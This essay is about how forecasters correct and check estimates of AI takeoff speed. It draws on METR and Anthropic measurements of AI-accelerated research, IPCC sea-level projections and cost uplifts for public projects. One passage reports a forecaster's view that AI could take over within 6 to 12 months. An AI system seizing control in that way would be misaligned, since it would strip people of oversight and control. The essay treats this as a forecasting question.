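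Readers can also mistake the AI 2027 scenario for a median forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had moved from 2027 to 2028 by publication, and that other team members expected later dates. The team kept 2027 partly because it was still his most likely year. The post suggests reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile fast outcome, so progress at 75% of its pace doesn't show that the forecasters overestimated the speed of progress.

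### What companies' research shows about speed

Some of the 2026 evidence does bear on takeoff speed. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September, proposes that companies publish how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the AI agents, and how they divide their computing power. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

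That figure is close to the 20% at which Davidson starts measuring takeoff. If the two percentages measured the same thing, takeoff in AI research would have begun at Anthropic in the summer of 2026. The median of 4.3 years for research tasks in Davidson's simulations would then put full automation at the end of 2030. By contrast, Lifland and colleagues extrapolated a graph of automation levels at Anthropic and got a Superhuman AI Researcher in late 2027, which would mean a takeoff of about 15 months. They didn't allow for AI speeding up research any further, and including that speedup would make the takeoff even shorter.

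The two percentages aren't quite comparable, because Davidson counts tasks that AI could readily do and Anthropic counts work that AI actually led. AI can often do work that nobody has given it yet, so it may have passed Davidson's 20% well before August. Takeoff would then be longer than 15 months even if it ended on the same date.

METR's report is more thorough but harder to check. METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, conducted about 15 interviews and studied internal data on computing power, staff numbers and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the main measurement. On a combined index of benchmarks, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had since March 2024 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9.

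Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later improvement, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

The difference matters for any correction. If AI caused 80% of the acceleration, as METR guesses, an increase of 0.9 gives the 1.7-fold speed-up that Lifland and colleagues calculated. An increase of 0.4 gives only a 1.3-fold speed-up, which would have surprised them much less.

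Outsiders can't easily choose between these figures. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Cotra works backwards from the doubled pace to how much AI must be helping each researcher. Her argument has three steps.

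1. Better software is only one source of progress, since companies also use more computing power. If computing power grows at its old rate, software has to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. She uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it.
2. If labour and experiments matter equally to software research and experiment compute hasn't grown any faster, the boost to labour must be the square of the boost to software progress, or about 4 to 9.
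3. Faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes ever more labour. Cotra's rough estimate for today is a boost of 10.

Anthropic's staff informally report a boost of about 12. Cotra finds the agreement surprisingly good. She argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

The agreement is weaker evidence about experiment compute than it might seem. With ten times the labour, Davidson's formula gives research 3.2 times its old pace if there is no ceiling, and 2.4 times if the bottleneck is severe. Cotra's range for software progress is too wide to distinguish between these figures. With a hundred times the labour, they would be 10 and 3.9, a gap that METR could probably detect. So a forecaster who has lengthened their takeoff estimate to account for a severe bottleneck has no strong reason yet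 to drop the correction, but may have one fairly soon.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, at first accepted METR's findings but grew less comfortable with what people inferred from them. He argues that growth in experiment compute probably explains part of the acceleration. This growth also complicates estimates of r from past data.

His other objection concerns the end of takeoff. People who expect a long gap between a superhuman AI researcher and AI that beats experts at everything usually point to obstacles outside AI research, such as the need to collect data in medicine or law. METR measured progress only in AI research, so its report doesn't weaken the case for correcting estimates to account for slow data collection in those fields.

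Many forecasters have changed their minds. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who once made a well-known case for slow takeoff, now expects very rapid progress very soon and thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz also notes that many sceptics remain. A change of mind is more informative when it comes from a former advocate of slow takeoff than from someone who has long believed in fast takeoff, but neither is an outcome that can be used to score a correction.

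### Sea-level projections that left out ice flow

Climate science has a well-documented example of a known omission that was mostly one-sided. The Fourth Assessment Report (2007) of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) projected that the sea would rise 0.18 to 0.59 metres by the 2090s. That range excluded future rapid changes in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica, because the models of the time couldn't simulate them. Faster flow would put more ice into the sea, raising it further.

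The IPCC stated the omission next to the numbers and declined to give an upper bound. It also roughly estimated the missing effect. If ice flow sped up in proportion to warming, the upper ends of the ranges would rise by 0.1 to 0.2 metres.

| IPCC report | Projected rise across scenarios | Treatment of rapid ice flow |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 0.18 to 0.59 m by 2090–2099 | Left out |
| 2013 | 0.26 to 0.82 m by 2081–2100 | Included |
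| 2021 | 0.28 to 1.01 m by 2100 | Included, with a separate warning about extreme ice loss |

These rows use different emissions scenarios, end dates and starting points, so comparing them exaggerates or hides some of the change. The 2013 report also gives a projection for A1B, one of the 2007 scenarios, which allows a fairer comparison. For A1B, the range rose from 0.21–0.48 metres to 0.37–0.69 metres. Adding the 2007 allowance to the old upper limit gives 0.58 to 0.68 metres, and the higher figure almost matches the new upper limit.

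The rough correction therefore worked well at the upper end. The IPCC had offered the allowance only for the tops of the ranges, so it did not correct the lower end, which rose by 0.16 metres. The middle of the range rose by a factor of about 1.5. Rapid ice flow accounted for only part of that increase, because scientists had also improved their models of glaciers and of surface melting on the ice sheets.

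The 2021 report changed the main projections much less. For the highest emissions, the top of the likely range by 2100 rose from 0.98 to 1.01 metres. But the IPCC warned that it couldn't rule out a rise approaching 2 metres, because scientists still disagreed about how quickly parts of Antarctica might collapse. After fourteen years of research, they had roughly settled the correction to the middle of the distribution, but not to the extreme tail.

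This is still a comparison between forecasts, since sea level in 2100 can't be measured yet. Climate scientists are better placed than takeoff forecasters because satellites measure the ice sheets every year and the physics of ice doesn't change while they study it. A modeller who leaves out ice flow can look up how much ice flowed into the sea last year, but takeoff forecasters have no measurements of how much a superhuman AI researcher would speed up chip production.

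### Uplifts for public projects

Governments have a more practical reason to correct forecasts, because their projects regularly cost more than planned. Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002), in *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, compared estimated and final costs for 258 transport projects. About nine in ten cost more than estimated. Rail projects exceeded their estimates by 45% on average and roads by 20%. Estimates hadn't become more accurate in 70 years.

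The UK Treasury responded with standard uplifts for what it calls optimism bias. It based the following upper and lower bounds on a 2002 review of 50 large British projects by the consultancy Mott MacDonald.

| Type of project | Added to duration | Added to capital cost |
|---|---|---|
| Standard buildings | 1% to 4% | 2% to 24% |
| Non-standard buildings | 2% to 39% | 4% to 51% |
| Standard civil engineering | 1% to 20% | 3% to 44% |
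| Non-standard civil engineering | 3% to 25% | 6% to 66% |
| Equipment and development | 10% to 54% | 10% to 200% |

Planners start from the upper bound and reduce it only as far as they can show they have dealt with the causes of past overruns. A £100 million tunnel of an unusual design would start at £166 million. If the planners show they have managed 40% of the risk, the uplift falls from £66 million to about £40 million.

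Bent Flyvbjerg's method, reference-class forecasting, uses the whole distribution of past overruns rather than two bounds. A planner finds a group of similar finished projects, sees how far each exceeded its estimate, and adds a percentage, called an uplift, to the new project's estimate based on how much risk of overrun is acceptable. In 2004 Flyvbjerg and the consultancy COWI calculated uplifts for Britain's Department for Transport. A rail project needed an uplift of 40% for an even chance of staying within budget, and 57% for an 80% chance. The figures for roads were 15% and 32%.

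One of the first British uses was for a planned tram line in Edinburgh. The 57% uplift raised its base estimate from £255 million to about £400 million. The city never built that line as planned. The tramway that opened in 2014 cost £776 million against a budget of £545 million and was shorter than the council had intended. A single project can't show whether the method works, since a forecast that allows for a 20% chance of an overrun should sometimes be followed by one.

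Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016), in *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management*, tested reference class forecasting on 56 finished projects, mostly in construction. It predicted cost and duration better than the alternatives they tried, including Monte Carlo simulation. It did best when the past projects closely resembled the one being forecast. This is the most direct evidence from any field that correcting a model's output for past errors can beat the model alone.

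Researchers still disagree about which estimate to measure overruns from. Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui object that Flyvbjerg uses an early estimate, so some of the extra cost comes from planners later deciding to build something bigger. Overruns are much smaller when measured from the signed contract. An uplift is therefore valid only for estimates made at the same stage as those in the reference class, just as a correction factor for takeoff applies only between the endpoints it was calculated for.

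### Why takeoff has no reference class

Planners can correct railway cost estimates because many railways have been finished, each has an estimated and a final cost in the same currency, and new railways resemble old ones. None of these conditions holds for AI takeoff.

Rail overruns averaged 45%, with a standard deviation of 38 percentage points. The standard error of an average is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of cases, so three projects would be enough to put the average overrun about two standard errors above zero. For takeoff, suppose a model's errors are as spread out as Davidson's simulated takeoff times, with a standard deviation of 1.07 on the logarithmic scale. A correction factor of 1.5 is 0.41 on that scale. Detecting it equally clearly would take:

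n = (2 × 1.07 ÷ 0.41)² ≈ 28 takeoffs

There will probably be only one AI takeoff. Even if forecasters observe all of it, they won't be able to tell whether correcting an estimate by a factor of 1.5 was right or merely lucky. They would learn more from an error of a factor of ten, but by then it would be too late to use the information.

Smaller episodes of AI progress could serve as a substitute reference class. The AI Futures Project estimated how quickly AI's research taste would improve from how quickly AI had passed through the range of human performance on various tasks. There are many such episodes, and researchers have measured some of them well. They are useful for correcting a model's inputs, but much less useful for correcting its feedback loop, because humans did the research in almost all of them, rather than the AI that was improving.

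Standard uplifts also depend on knowing whether estimates are usually too high or too low. Nine in ten transport projects exceeded their estimates, so the Treasury can sensibly require planners to justify a smaller uplift. When recent AI forecasts have been wrong, they have mostly underestimated progress, so a rule that made forecasters start from a longer takeoff and justify a shorter one would have no comparable record to support it.

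### Checks to write down in advance

Forecasters can still make their corrections easier to judge, starting by recording their forecasts both with and without the correction, for the same milestone and conditions. The AI Futures Project found in August 2026 that it had not been doing this. Its documentation implied that its forecasts allowed for slowdowns from causes such as government intervention, but the forecasters hadn't thought much about such slowdowns, and some had explicitly assumed the opposite. They now forecast what happens if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Nobody can judge how well they corrected for slowdowns before, because it isn't clear that they did.

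Each correction also needs a numerical size. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Ryan Greenblatt could identify one of his errors because he had written down a number. He had expected that when results are easy and cheap to verify, AI could complete software tasks about four times as long as those it can complete in METR's standard set. The ratio turned out to be about 20. If he had predicted only that AI would do better on easily verified tasks, he would have counted the forecast as a success.

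Along with the size of the correction and the reason for it, the forecaster should write down what observation would reverse it. Kokotajlo did something similar in December 2025, when he wrote that AI revenue growing fourfold or more in 2026 would be evidence for shorter timelines, and that growth of twofold or less would be evidence for longer ones. The leading AI companies then had annual revenue of roughly $20 billion. By July 2026, according to Todd, OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached an annual rate of $100 billion. Because Kokotajlo had named the threshold in advance, he couldn't easily explain the result away.

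For takeoff speed, a forecaster's list might look like this:

| Correction | Reason | Observation that would reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply by 1.5 or more | Experiment compute severely limits research | Labour is worth a hundred times as much as before AI, and research runs at nearly ten times its old pace instead of four |
| Add several months | A law or agreement makes companies wait between models | The law fails, or companies find a way to keep improving models during the wait |
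| Multiply by less than 1 | AI speeds up chip production | A year after the Automated Coder, new chip factories still take as long to build |
| Add time after AI research is automated | Data in other fields takes long to collect | AI overtakes experts in fields with little data as quickly as it did in coding |

The second row should have a wider range than the others because whether governments or companies will pause is a political question. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviewed *What 2026 Looks Like*, a set of predictions that Kokotajlo published in 2021. The technical predictions were mostly right, including the size of the largest training run of 2024, but the political and cultural ones were mostly wrong. A good record on benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that someone can predict a pause.

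Observations made well before takeoff ends can then help show which of the two recorded forecasts is better. Suppose a model gives a 4% chance of some rapid speed-up by a certain date, and a forecaster who expects hidden delays lowers this to 2%. If the speed-up happens, someone who had considered the two versions equally good should now favour the uncorrected one by two to one, because it gave the event twice the probability. If the speed-up doesn't happen, the odds hardly change, because the two versions gave that outcome similar probabilities of 96% and 98%. A forecaster who wants to learn quickly should therefore choose observations on which the two forecasts differ widely, and set a date for each before any decisions that depend on it.
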